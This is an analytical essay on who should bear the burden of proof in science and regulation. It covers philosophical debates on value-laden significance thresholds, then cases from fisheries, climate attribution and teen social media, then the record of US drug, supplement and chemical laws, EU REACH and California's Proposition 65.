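Scientists have good reason to guard against false positives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a false assertion that enters the body of knowledge distorts later work, whereas researchers who miss a real effect may still find it later. This reasoning suits research better than policy, because people may be exposed to a harmful pesticide, for example, before researchers detect the harm.

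The convention of assuming no effect until a study shows one favours whoever gains from a finding of no effect, which is not always industry. When the question is whether a product is safe, the maker gains. But when a drug company has to show that its drug works, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so a weak study hurts the company.

Reversing the null hypothesis also does not make weak data stronger. Suppose the pesticide's maker had to reject the hypothesis that exposure at least doubles the rate of the illness, using an equally strict test. If the pesticide were harmless, the maker would succeed about 17 percent of the time with 200 people in each group and about 89 percent of the time with 2,000. When studies are small, the side with the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it.

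### Whether the threshold is a value judgment

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that doing science itself requires ethical judgments.

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one they must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
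4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner argued that people should demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug's toxic ingredient is not present in a lethal dose than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also quoted a statistics textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, which had become established without rigid theoretical justification.

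Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which is not part of the hypothesis. A general scientific law is relevant to countless decisions, and the consequences of a mistake differ in each, so no single threshold could suit them all. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to act on them, though he conceded that this was not a fully satisfactory position.

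This fits the weighing view well, since the toxicologist can report a 30 percent chance of damage and the minister can compare it with the decision threshold.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that to report a probability of 30 percent is to accept the hypothesis that it is 30 percent, which itself requires a value judgment. This seems too quick, because people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a statement about how confident they are. But an adviser who writes a number in a report is asserting it, and has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to publish. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must communicate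 results. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, calls an outcome "likely" from 66 percent upwards and "about as likely as not" from 33 to 66 percent. Advisers whose best estimate is near 66 percent have to choose a label, and they know roughly how readers will react to each.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds such choices in how researchers classify their data, before anyone calculates a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, or none, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancer risks overstating dioxin's danger,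 and one who doesn't risks understating it. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation with lower counts helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

One answer is to report both counts. If 10 slides in 50 are clearly cancerous and 8 are doubtful, the pathologist can publish a range of 20 to 36 percent and let the regulator choose. This works well for one choice, but a study with ten such choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible results, and Douglas points out that policymakers rarely have the expertise to interpret raw data. Scientists will therefore have to make many of these choices themselves, but they can still disclose the few that change the results most.

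Douglas thinks values help determine how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. Manson's worry about double counting still applies if scientists and regulators both lean towards caution. Jeffrey's division of labour avoids double counting, which is a reason to follow it as far as possible.

### Preferring false positives

Some writers on environmental law want regulators to openly relax the convention of requiring 95 percent confidence. The philosopher Carl Cranor argued in *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993) against holding agencies and courts to the standards of research science. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Lemons, Shrader-Frechette and Cranor (1997) argued that uncertainty is so pervasive in environmental and health research that people usually can't meet the burden of proof in American law. They saw a tension between the 95 percent rule, which keeps speculation out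 of science, and a precautionary policy.

To see what a looser rule would do, suppose a government tests 1,000 chemicals in studies with 2,000 people in each group. Of these, 100 double the rate of the illness being studied and 900 are harmless.

| Significance level | Harmful chemicals flagged | Harmful chemicals missed | Harmless chemicals flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 74 | 26 | about 23 |
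| 20 percent | 91 | 9 | 90 |

Half of the chance results make a harmless chemical look protective rather than harmful. The looser rule catches 17 more harmful chemicals and wrongly flags about 67 more harmless ones, so it is the better rule if missing a harmful chemical is more than about four times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

The table also partly supports Harris and Holm's objection that a bias towards caution distorts belief. Under the looser rule, about half of the flagged chemicals are harmless. A scientist who treated every flagged chemical as harmful would be badly misinformed, and so would a doctor who used the list to explain a patient's illness.

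The philosopher Martin Peterson tries to avoid this by applying the preference for false positives only to decision-makers, who he thinks should aim for beliefs that protect health even if those beliefs are not the most likely to be true. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he came to treat precaution as a rule for belief after arguing that no version of it can reasonably guide decisions with possibly fatal outcomes. But regulators with distorted beliefs will make mistakes elsewhere, for example when choosing a substitute for a product they wrongly think is dangerous. A regulator can get the same protection by restricting a chemical that has a 30 percent chance of being harmful while still believing that it is probably harmless.

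A European Environment Agency review of past regulation supports Steel's claim that harmful overreactions have been rare. The few false positives it found had mainly economic costs, although the American response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths. The review probably understates the number of false positives, because once a government bans a product nobody collects much more evidence about it, so the agency responsible might never discover that the ban was a mistake.

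### Reversing the null in fisheries

Fisheries scientists have particular reason to worry about statistical power, because fish populations vary a great deal and are hard to count. *Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management* (Peterman, 1990) reported on a survey of fisheries and aquatic science papers that had failed to reject a null hypothesis. Of these, 98 percent didn't report power, and 52 percent drew conclusions as if the null hypothesis were true.

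Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 5 percent a year, and an annual survey estimates its size with a typical error of 30 percent. If the size of the error is known, the usual test has about an 8 percent chance of detecting the decline after 5 surveys, 34 percent after 10 and 82 percent after 15, by which time about half the fish are gone.

In 1992 Peterman and the legal scholar Michael M'Gonigle argued that regulators should check a study's statistical power before being reassured by a negative result, and act cautiously if the power was low. This was a modest proposal, since it left the test unchanged and only called for interpreting the results properly. In 1998 the marine ecologist Paul Dayton went further in *Science*, arguing that those who want to exploit marine resources should have to show that they will cause no ecologically significant long-term change.

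Under a strict version of Dayton's rule, a fleet would have to show that its stock was not shrinking by 5 percent a year. With the same noisy surveys, this would also take about 15 years of data, which the fleet might be able to get only by fishing. A National Academies case study lists reversing the burden as one of several remedies, along with more frequent sampling, a more conservative null hypothesis and formal decision analysis. Hilborn and Peterman similarly advise scientists to report uncertainties to managers, using decision analysis and power analysis. If a stock may be shrinking, the most useful response is probably to reduce the catch while the surveys continue, which doesn't require proof from either side.

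A formal reversal of the burden of proof can also be hard to maintain. *Science-based management in decline in the Southern Ocean* (2016) argues that "the burden of proof is being turned upside down" in the waters around Antarctica. The treaty for those waters commits its members to conservation, but countries that wanted to close areas to fishing faced demands to prove that fishing threatened those areas.

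### Human influence on the weather

Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, proposed reversing the null hypothesis in climate research. Studies of a flood or heatwave had usually started from the assumption that humans had no influence on it. Trenberth thought this reasonable before 2007, when the IPCC called global warming "unequivocal" and "very likely" the result of human activity. After that, he argued, the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claimed that humans had played no part in a particular change. Air can hold about 7 percent more moisture for each degree Celsius of warming, so every storm now forms in an altered environment.

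Trenberth's strongest evidence was the way scientists read negative results. Rainfall varies so much that a test often can't reject the hypothesis of no change, and people then report that humans had no effect, when the record is only too short or noisy. But he admitted that a reversed null has the same defect, because it has to be specific, such as "rainfall has increased by 5 percent", and the same noisy record can't disprove that either. He thought it more useful to estimate the size of the human contribution than to ask whether there was one.

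In *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis*, the climate scientist Curry (2011) opposed reversing the null hypothesis of no human influence on climate, and warned that funding might then go to attempts to disprove dangerous warming. In a blog post, Curry (2011) argued that "no human influence" was a useless null hypothesis because nearly everyone accepts that it is false, and rejecting it does not support the IPCC's claim that humans caused most of the recent warming. A relevant null would be that humans caused less than half, but Curry preferred to debate the size of the human share because that threshold would make 49 and 51 percent look importantly different.

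Allen (2011), in *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*, disagreed with both Trenberth and Curry. Human influence has made some weather events more likely and others less likely, and researchers need tests to find out which are which. Allen also took Curry to be recommending that scientists abandon hypothesis tests, which Curry denied. Allen seems right that Trenberth's general evidence doesn't settle particular cases, because scientists can be nearly certain that humans have warmed the planet and still doubt whether they influenced a particular flood. Despite their dispute, Trenberth and Curry would both rather measure the human contribution than test whether it is zero.

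The dispute continued over methods. The usual method compares the probability of a type of event in today's climate, p₁, with its probability in a climate without human influence, p₀. The share of the risk due to humans is 1 − p₀/p₁, so if warming has doubled the risk, that share is one half. Trenberth and others proposed an alternative, the storyline approach, in which researchers take the event as given and study how warming altered its severity.

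The two methods gave apparently conflicting answers about the 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. Martin Hoerling and colleagues found that warming had no effect on the chance of such an event, or perhaps reduced it. Trenberth and colleagues concluded that warming had added moisture to the storm and made the flood worse. Both answers could be correct, because a type of storm can become both rarer and wetter.

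Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd (2019), in *Severe Weather Event Attribution*, argue that the controversy is heated because the two sides disagree about which error is worse. Peter Stott and other defenders of the usual method worry about overstating human influence, which might lead towns to prepare for the wrong disasters, while advocates of storylines worry about understating it. Stott also objects that an approach that considers only heat and moisture will always find a human role. This objection is serious if a storyline is used to decide whether humans played a role, since a method that always finds one cannot answer that question, but it is weaker if the question is how much extra rain fell. Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, conclude that neither approach is right in any absolute sense, because how much society should fear each error depends on the context.

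Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* that climate scientists demand more proof than civil courts do. Climate scientists commonly require 90 or 95 percent confidence before making a claim, whereas a civil court requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. Thomas Knutson and colleagues reached different conclusions about tropical cyclones under the two standards. Under the 95 percent standard, they had low confidence that humans had affected the intensity of cyclones in any ocean basin. Under the "more likely than not" standard, ten of the eleven researchers judged that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense since the early 1980s, and eight judged that humans had contributed.

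Lloyd and colleagues are right that a judge who hears "not significant" may wrongly conclude "not proven" in the civil sense. But a 95 percent confidence level describes how rarely a test finds an effect when none exists, whereas a court wants the probability that the claim is true. If there are strong background reasons to expect an effect, the claim may be far more likely than not even when the result just misses significance, and without such reasons it may be doubtful even when the result is significant. Scientists could help the court without relaxing their standards by reporting the probability itself, as Jeffrey wanted.

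### Social media and teenagers

In 2023 two American bodies reviewed the research on social media and young people's health. In May the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children and adolescents. In December a National Academies committee concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Both conclusions can be right, because Murthy started from a presumption of danger and the committee looked for evidence of harm.

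The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He thinks his critics demand the certainty of a criminal trial when the question is closer to product safety. He argues that if parents and schools restrict social media and he is wrong, they lose little and can reverse course, but if they do nothing and he is right, the damage is large and lasting. Under the decision threshold, if the harm prevented would be nine times the harm of a needless restriction, a 10 percent chance that he is right would be enough to justify restricting social media.

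The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found associations that were absent, small or mixed. Studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used the platforms more. Odgers also warned that the focus on phones could distract people from other causes of distress. In 2024 more than 140 Australian academics and organisations signed an open letter calling a ban too blunt an instrument. Some isolated teenagers find friends and support online, and a ban might harm them greatly. The possible harm from restrictions is a better criticism of Haidt's argument than the dispute over evidence, since a small chance of a large harm justifies a restriction only if the restriction itself does little harm.

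The correlations are small by the usual standards. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge reply that this figure combines girls with boys and social media with television, and that the correlation for girls and social media is roughly 0.15 to 0.20.

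The percent of variation a factor explains is a poor guide to its importance. If half of a population is exposed to the pesticide and exposure doubles the illness from 1 to 2 percent, exposure explains less than 0.2 percent of the variation in who falls ill, yet it causes half of the cases among the exposed. The correlations, however large, can't show the direction of causation.

Experiments on reducing social media use have found similar effects on well-being. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect of about 0.09, which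 was not statistically significant, and he took this as evidence against harm. People often cite the nearly identical estimate from Allcott's experiment as evidence of harm.

An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is small for one person. But if 10 percent of teenagers are depressed and giving up social media improved everyone's score by that much, the share would fall to about 8.5 percent, or 15,000 fewer depressed teenagers in every million. An experiment needs roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect. With 100 in each group, the chance is about 10 percent.

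The larger experiments studied adults, though, and removed one person at a time. Haidt argues that a teenager who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay, so the benefit would be larger if they all left together. That is plausible, but it means the existing experiments can neither confirm nor refute the policy he proposes.

Australia has tried something close to it. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but the law doesn't punish children or parents. In January 2026 the online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure is evidence of compliance but doesn't measure mental health, and a teenager who loses one account may open another.

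The law requires an independent review within two years. Because the law took effect nationwide on one day, the reviewers have no unaffected Australian teenagers to use as a comparison group. They can compare Australia with other countries, or 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but a 16-year-old whose friends have left the platforms is affected too. If depression fell from 10 percent to 8.5, other factors could explain the drop, and if it didn't fall, other factors could have hidden a real benefit. The restriction is now the status quo, so if the review is inconclusive, critics who said nobody had proved that the platforms cause harm may have to prove that the restriction does no good.

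## What happened when laws moved the burden

Some other laws that moved the burden of proof have operated for decades, so there is more evidence about their effects than about those of Australia's age limit. But separating their effects from those of other changes is often just as hard.

| Law | Who must show what | Standard | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Company: the drug is safe | Adequate tests | Off sale for 60 days, then on sale unless the regulator objects |
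| US drugs, 1962 | Company: the drug is safe and works | Substantial evidence from controlled studies | Off sale until the regulator approves |
| US supplements, 1994 | Regulator: the product poses a significant or unreasonable risk | More likely than not | On sale |
| US chemicals, 1976 | Regulator: the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and no gentler remedy would do | Substantial evidence | On sale |
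| EU chemicals, 2006 | Company: basic safety data. Regulator: unacceptable risk, before it restricts anything | A complete file | Off sale without a file, on sale with one |
| California's Proposition 65, 1986 | Company: exposure to a listed chemical is below a set level | More likely than not | On sale, with a warning |

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

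The best-known test of that rule was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence until news of the birth defects arrived from Germany. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug, contrary to the common account, but was still reviewing it and might eventually have approved it. The article also quotes two drug researchers who thought that the stricter law Congress passed in response in 1962 would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for making companies show safety, as the 1938 law already did, but weak evidence for the 1962 change.

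The 1962 law required companies to show that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval however long it took. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs based on a molecule not previously sold in the country. From 1963 to 1970, the average fell to 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how much of this fall the law caused and whether the law was worth it.

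1. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the number of new drugs in the years before 1962.
2. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the agency, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962.
3. Peltzman treated the gap of about 25 drugs a year as the effect of the law. He valued the missing drugs by the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and the price.
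4. He then subtracted the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work, relying partly on experts' ratings.

The lost benefits were much larger than the savings. Peltzman estimated that the net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), a summary in the magazine *Reason*, gives a net cost of $300 to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

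The third step is the most doubtful. The annual number of new drugs peaked in 1959 and had roughly halved by 1962, before the law could have had much effect, although some companies may have seen it coming. Britain tightened its safety checks after thalidomide but didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Economists who compared the two countries in 1978 found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research would have declined as much as British research without the law, then the law roughly halved research productivity, which is a large effect but only part of the decline. British companies also sold drugs in America, so the comparison may understate the law's effect.

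Peltzman may also have undercounted the waste that the law prevented. The law applied to drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had ruled on all but 167 of these 3,443 products. It judged 1,051, about 31 percent, not effective. Some of those may have worked, because the FDA ruled against a product if its maker couldn't supply good evidence, but it is hard to believe that most did.

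Critics of the FDA also pointed to drugs that Europeans could already buy. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that a heart drug called practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. By then, British doctors were finding that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Similar drugs without those side effects do save many heart patients, and Americans got them later than Europeans did. So Wardell was right that the delay led to avoidable deaths, although he chose the wrong drug as his example. A rule that keeps out good and bad products together should be expected to have roughly this mix of effects.

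By 1976, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to another Cato Institute paper. The law didn't cause all of that increase, since researchers everywhere were adopting larger and better controlled trials.

### Supplements

For dietary supplements, Congress moved the burden the other way. Under a 1994 law, a company can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without showing that they are safe or effective. The FDA may remove a product that poses a "significant or unreasonable risk", but the government must prove every element of the case. For ingredients new to the market since 1994, companies must send the FDA some evidence of safety 75 days before selling them. The number of products grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to more than 55,000 in 2012, but by then the FDA had received adequate notices for only about 170 new ingredients.

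The test case was ephedra, a stimulant herb that people took to lose weight. In 1997, after hundreds of reports of heart attacks, strokes and seizures, the FDA proposed to limit the dose. Government auditors found that the agency had based the limit on a handful of reports, and in 2000 the FDA withdrew most of the proposal. Metabolife, the largest seller, meanwhile had more than 14,000 customer complaints. It had no legal duty to give these to the agency and didn't do so until 2002. The FDA banned ephedra in April 2004, by which time it had reports of 155 deaths. The ban followed the death of a professional baseball player and a review that found users lost only about two pounds a month more than people on a placebo.

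The FDA's ephedra rule took almost seven years from the first proposal, and litigation continued after that. In 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the FDA had not proved low doses dangerous. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2006, holding that the agency could weigh risks against benefits and had met its burden. This comparison helped the FDA because even a modest risk is unreasonable if a product has almost no benefit.

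The ephedra case supports the argument that companies have little reason to supply evidence of harm when the regulator bears the burden of proof. In 2006, Congress responded by requiring companies to report serious injuries, which gave the FDA more information but left the agency with the rest of the burden. But one dangerous product doesn't show that the 1994 law did more harm than good, because nobody has measured what consumers gained from the other products.

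### The American chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also put the burden on the regulator. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and the law let companies keep selling them without tests. To restrict one, EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk". Sachs notes that this phrase appears more than 35 times in the act, with the burden on EPA every time. By the late 1990s, three studies had looked for basic health screening results on the roughly 3,000 chemicals made or imported in the largest amounts. Roe (2002), in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy*, reports that an environmental group found the results incomplete for 71 percent of a sample, EPA for 93 percent of the full set, and the chemical industry's own association for 94 percent.

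Even asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer, was hard to restrict. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all products containing asbestos and issued it in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but the Toxic Substances Control Act required the least burdensome remedy that would work, and EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing, not with labels or limits on particular uses. The judges thought some of the costs absurd, noting that toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as EPA expected its bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings to save. They also found that EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as car brakes that might work less well.

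The burden of proof was only part of EPA's problem, although people often cite the case to show that such a burden paralyses a regulator. The requirement to rule out every milder remedy caused much of the difficulty, and a company that had to prove that no safer alternative existed would also have found its task very hard. After the ruling, EPA issued no further bans or limits on existing chemicals under that part of the act for more than two decades. In the act's first forty years, the agency used the power on about five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It did not issue another asbestos ban until 2024.

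Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. It removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome regulation, told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. EPA still has to prove its case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025), companies first tested the new rules in court over methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers that can kill people who breathe it in closed rooms.

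Bergeson (2026) explains in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* that in 2020 EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of methylene chloride's 53 uses. In 2024 EPA banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict limits. For a full working day the limit was 2 parts per million, while the older workplace limit was 25. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule. According to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the two main reasons were that EPA had made one finding for the chemical as a whole instead of one for each use, and that it had assumed without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment. The 2024 bans and limits no longer apply while EPA starts again.

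The court also held EPA to a standard of substantial evidence, which *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes as more rigorous than the one in ordinary administrative law. EPA had again lost after years of work, under a law that Congress had rewritten to prevent such losses. But this is only one court's ruling, and EPA could still repair the rule by gathering evidence about each use.

For new chemicals, the 2016 law moved the burden further. Before then, a company could start production if EPA did not object within 90 days. Now EPA must first decide that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. Auditors found that from 2017 to 2022 EPA finished less than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days. Congress had made the same change for drugs in 1962, with a similar effect. A Senate committee paper, reproduced by the hazardous materials certification body IHMM, criticizes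 the process for new chemicals as "both uncertain and costly" and as discouraging new products, including some that would have replaced more dangerous ones.

Congress has been considering further changes. A Senate draft from early 2026 would set a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating (Hill Heat, *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026*, 2026). Under that standard, EPA could not act on a 30 percent chance of harm, however serious. Lawmakers postponed the amendments before the midterm elections. They extended EPA's power to charge companies fees for its reviews only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

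### No data, no market

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and covers both old and new chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, with a file on its hazards and uses, or stop selling it. Companies had until 2010 to register the substances they sold in the largest volumes and until 2018 to register those they sold in the smallest. By the last deadline, about 13,600 companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 filings.

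Many of the files were poor. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 and found important information missing in 211, or 74 percent. It had picked many of them because they looked worrying, so the share among all files is probably lower. German government scientists who examined files for the highest-volume chemicals judged about a third deficient. Many files also rely on results from similar chemicals instead of new tests, which spares animals and saves money but is sometimes misleading. The Union has since raised the share of files that the agency must check from 5 to 20 percent.

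The European Commission estimated that meeting the first two deadlines cost companies €2.3 to €2.6 billion, more than it had forecast. The number of lost products is uncertain. Officials received far fewer registrations in 2018 than they had prepared for. Some companies probably dropped substances that weren't worth the cost of registering, but officials may also have overestimated how many were on sale.

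REACH moved the burden of production, but only part of the burden of persuasion. Once a company has filed its data on a substance, it may keep selling it while the authorities decide whether to restrict it, and to restrict it they must show an unacceptable risk. Companies have to apply for permission only for a short list of especially hazardous substances. In July 2026 the Commission reported only 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, with six more near completion, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Some restrictions cover hundreds of related substances, so the count understates how many chemicals are restricted. Even so, companies have supplied data on thousands of chemicals that the authorities have not yet acted on.

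Enforcement is weakest at the border. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that 2,603 inspections in 29 countries found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Importers who ignore the rule avoid the burden of proof and undercut companies that paid for tests.

In 2020, the Commission announced a revision of REACH to improve both the files and the enforcement. An internal review board rejected the first draft in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). In April 2026, the Commission dropped the revision for its current term, arguing that companies needed stability. It plans to change technical requirements instead. Weizman (2026), in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, describes this as a way to bypass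 the European Parliament and a win for the chemical industry. Industry groups welcomed the decision. The Food Packaging Forum cites a campaign group's count of 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, and 14 with civil society.

### California's Proposition 65

California voters moved the burden in 1986 with Proposition 65. The state keeps a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and any business that exposes people to one must warn them. The California Health and Safety Code's *Exemptions from Warning Requirement* (2018) excuses an exposure if the business can show that it poses no significant risk over a lifetime. For carcinogens, that means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people.

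Defenders of the law say this sped up the setting of exposure limits. The claim comes mainly from Roe, the law's principal author. Roe reports that California published limits for 282 chemicals in less than five years on a budget of about $5 million a year, while EPA spent about $81 million a year on chemical risk assessment and produced less than a tenth as many. Under the federal provision on hazardous air pollutants, EPA had set only seven standards in 20 years. If the California effort lasted four budget years, each limit cost about $70,000.

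Roe argues that the burden changed what industry wanted. Under federal law, companies lose nothing when a limit is missing, so they have reason to fight each limit. In California, when a limit is missing, a company must prove in court that its own exposures are safe. Companies therefore wanted limits, and none challenged any of the 282 in court.

Roe also considers other explanations for the speed. The governor for most of the period had campaigned against the law, so it didn't come from political support. California's rules are as open to legal challenge as federal ones. The limit for lead was at least ten times stricter than federal standards, so the limits weren't all trivial.

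Most of the science, however, came from EPA's own files. This supports Roe's point that federal officials could have set more limits with what they knew, but it also makes comparing the budgets unfair, because EPA's money had paid for some of the research that California used. A federal standard requires companies to do something, whereas a California limit exempts them from giving a warning, so there is less to dispute. California had also already settled how much risk was too much, which federal agencies must often argue about case by case.

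Setting limits faster also made them somewhat less accurate. About 140 of the limits came from a shortcut that calculated a chemical's potency from a database of animal studies. Cranor's *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* says the shortcut took about a day per chemical, while the slower method took between half a person-year and five person-years. The state could compare 74 of the shortcut's results with its slower calculations, and 86 percent of those were within a factor of about seven. The shortcut agreed with California's slow method better than EPA's slow method did. Cranor, who sat on the committee that recommended the shortcut, argues that a rough limit for every chemical protects people better than precise limits for a few. This is plausible as long as the errors aren't mostly in one direction.

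It is harder to tell whether the law made people safer. Roe finds that from 1988 to 1997, reported air emissions of the listed chemicals fell by about 85 percent in California and 50 percent elsewhere. Emissions of unlisted chemicals fell about as fast in California as in other states, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to California's general strictness. But at about the same time, California passed another law on toxic air emissions, which may have targeted many of the same chemicals.

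Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, used national blood and urine samples from 1999 to 2016 to track 37 chemicals, some listed by California and some not. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not a chemical was listed. After California listed bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient, its typical level fell by 15 percent, while the level of bisphenol S, an unlisted relative that can replace it, rose by 20 percent. Manufacturers usually reformulate products nationwide, so comparing the state with others can't establish how much of the decline California's listings caused. The substitution is more worrying, because a burden that applies only to listed chemicals encourages manufacturers to switch to unlisted ones that may not have been studied.

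The reversed burden also produces many needless warnings. A business that thinks its product is safe may still have to pay for an expert analysis and then defend it in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2017) says companies often post a warning even when the law doesn't require one. In a case Ceniceros describes, the plaintiff admitted having no evidence that the exposure was high enough to require a warning, but the court still put the burden on the business. A dissenting judge called the resulting settlements "judicial extortion" and wanted plaintiffs to show some reason for suspicion first, much as defenders of a two-stage rule propose.

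Courts have limited the law in another way. Acrylamide forms when people fry or roast starchy food, and the state listed it because of animal studies. Steptoe, a law firm that defends companies, notes that evidence in humans was lacking. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that the state could not require cancer warnings for acrylamide on food, because compelling companies to make a misleading statement violates free speech. The ruling in effect returned the burden of proof for acrylamide to the state.

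### How much the burden explains

The best-supported claim is that companies produce more safety data when they can't sell their products without it. Cranor cites a 1984 National Research Council review that estimated how many substances had no toxicity information.

| Type of product | Substances | No toxicity information | Safety review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals, high volume | 12,860 | 78 percent | No |
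| Industrial chemicals, lower volume | 13,911 | 76 percent | No |
| Cosmetics | 3,410 | 56 percent | No |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46 percent | Yes |
| Pesticides | 3,350 | 36 percent | Yes |
| Drugs | 1,815 | 25 percent | Yes |

The ranking fits the claim, but a company would probably test a pill more carefully than a solvent under any law, and the gap between cosmetics and food additives is modest. REACH is better evidence because it also covers industrial chemicals. In the late 1990s, complete basic screening results were public for only about 200 of America's 3,000 highest-volume chemicals. Even if three-quarters of the European files are deficient, more than 5,000 substances have adequate ones. The two regimes require different data, but that can't explain a gap this large.

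The evidence on delay is more mixed, because money and deadlines matter as much as the burden. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for targets for review times. The typical approval time for a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, although companies still had to prove the same things to the same standard. EPA's slow reviews of new chemicals may also be partly due to money, since fees pay for only about a quarter of that programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026).

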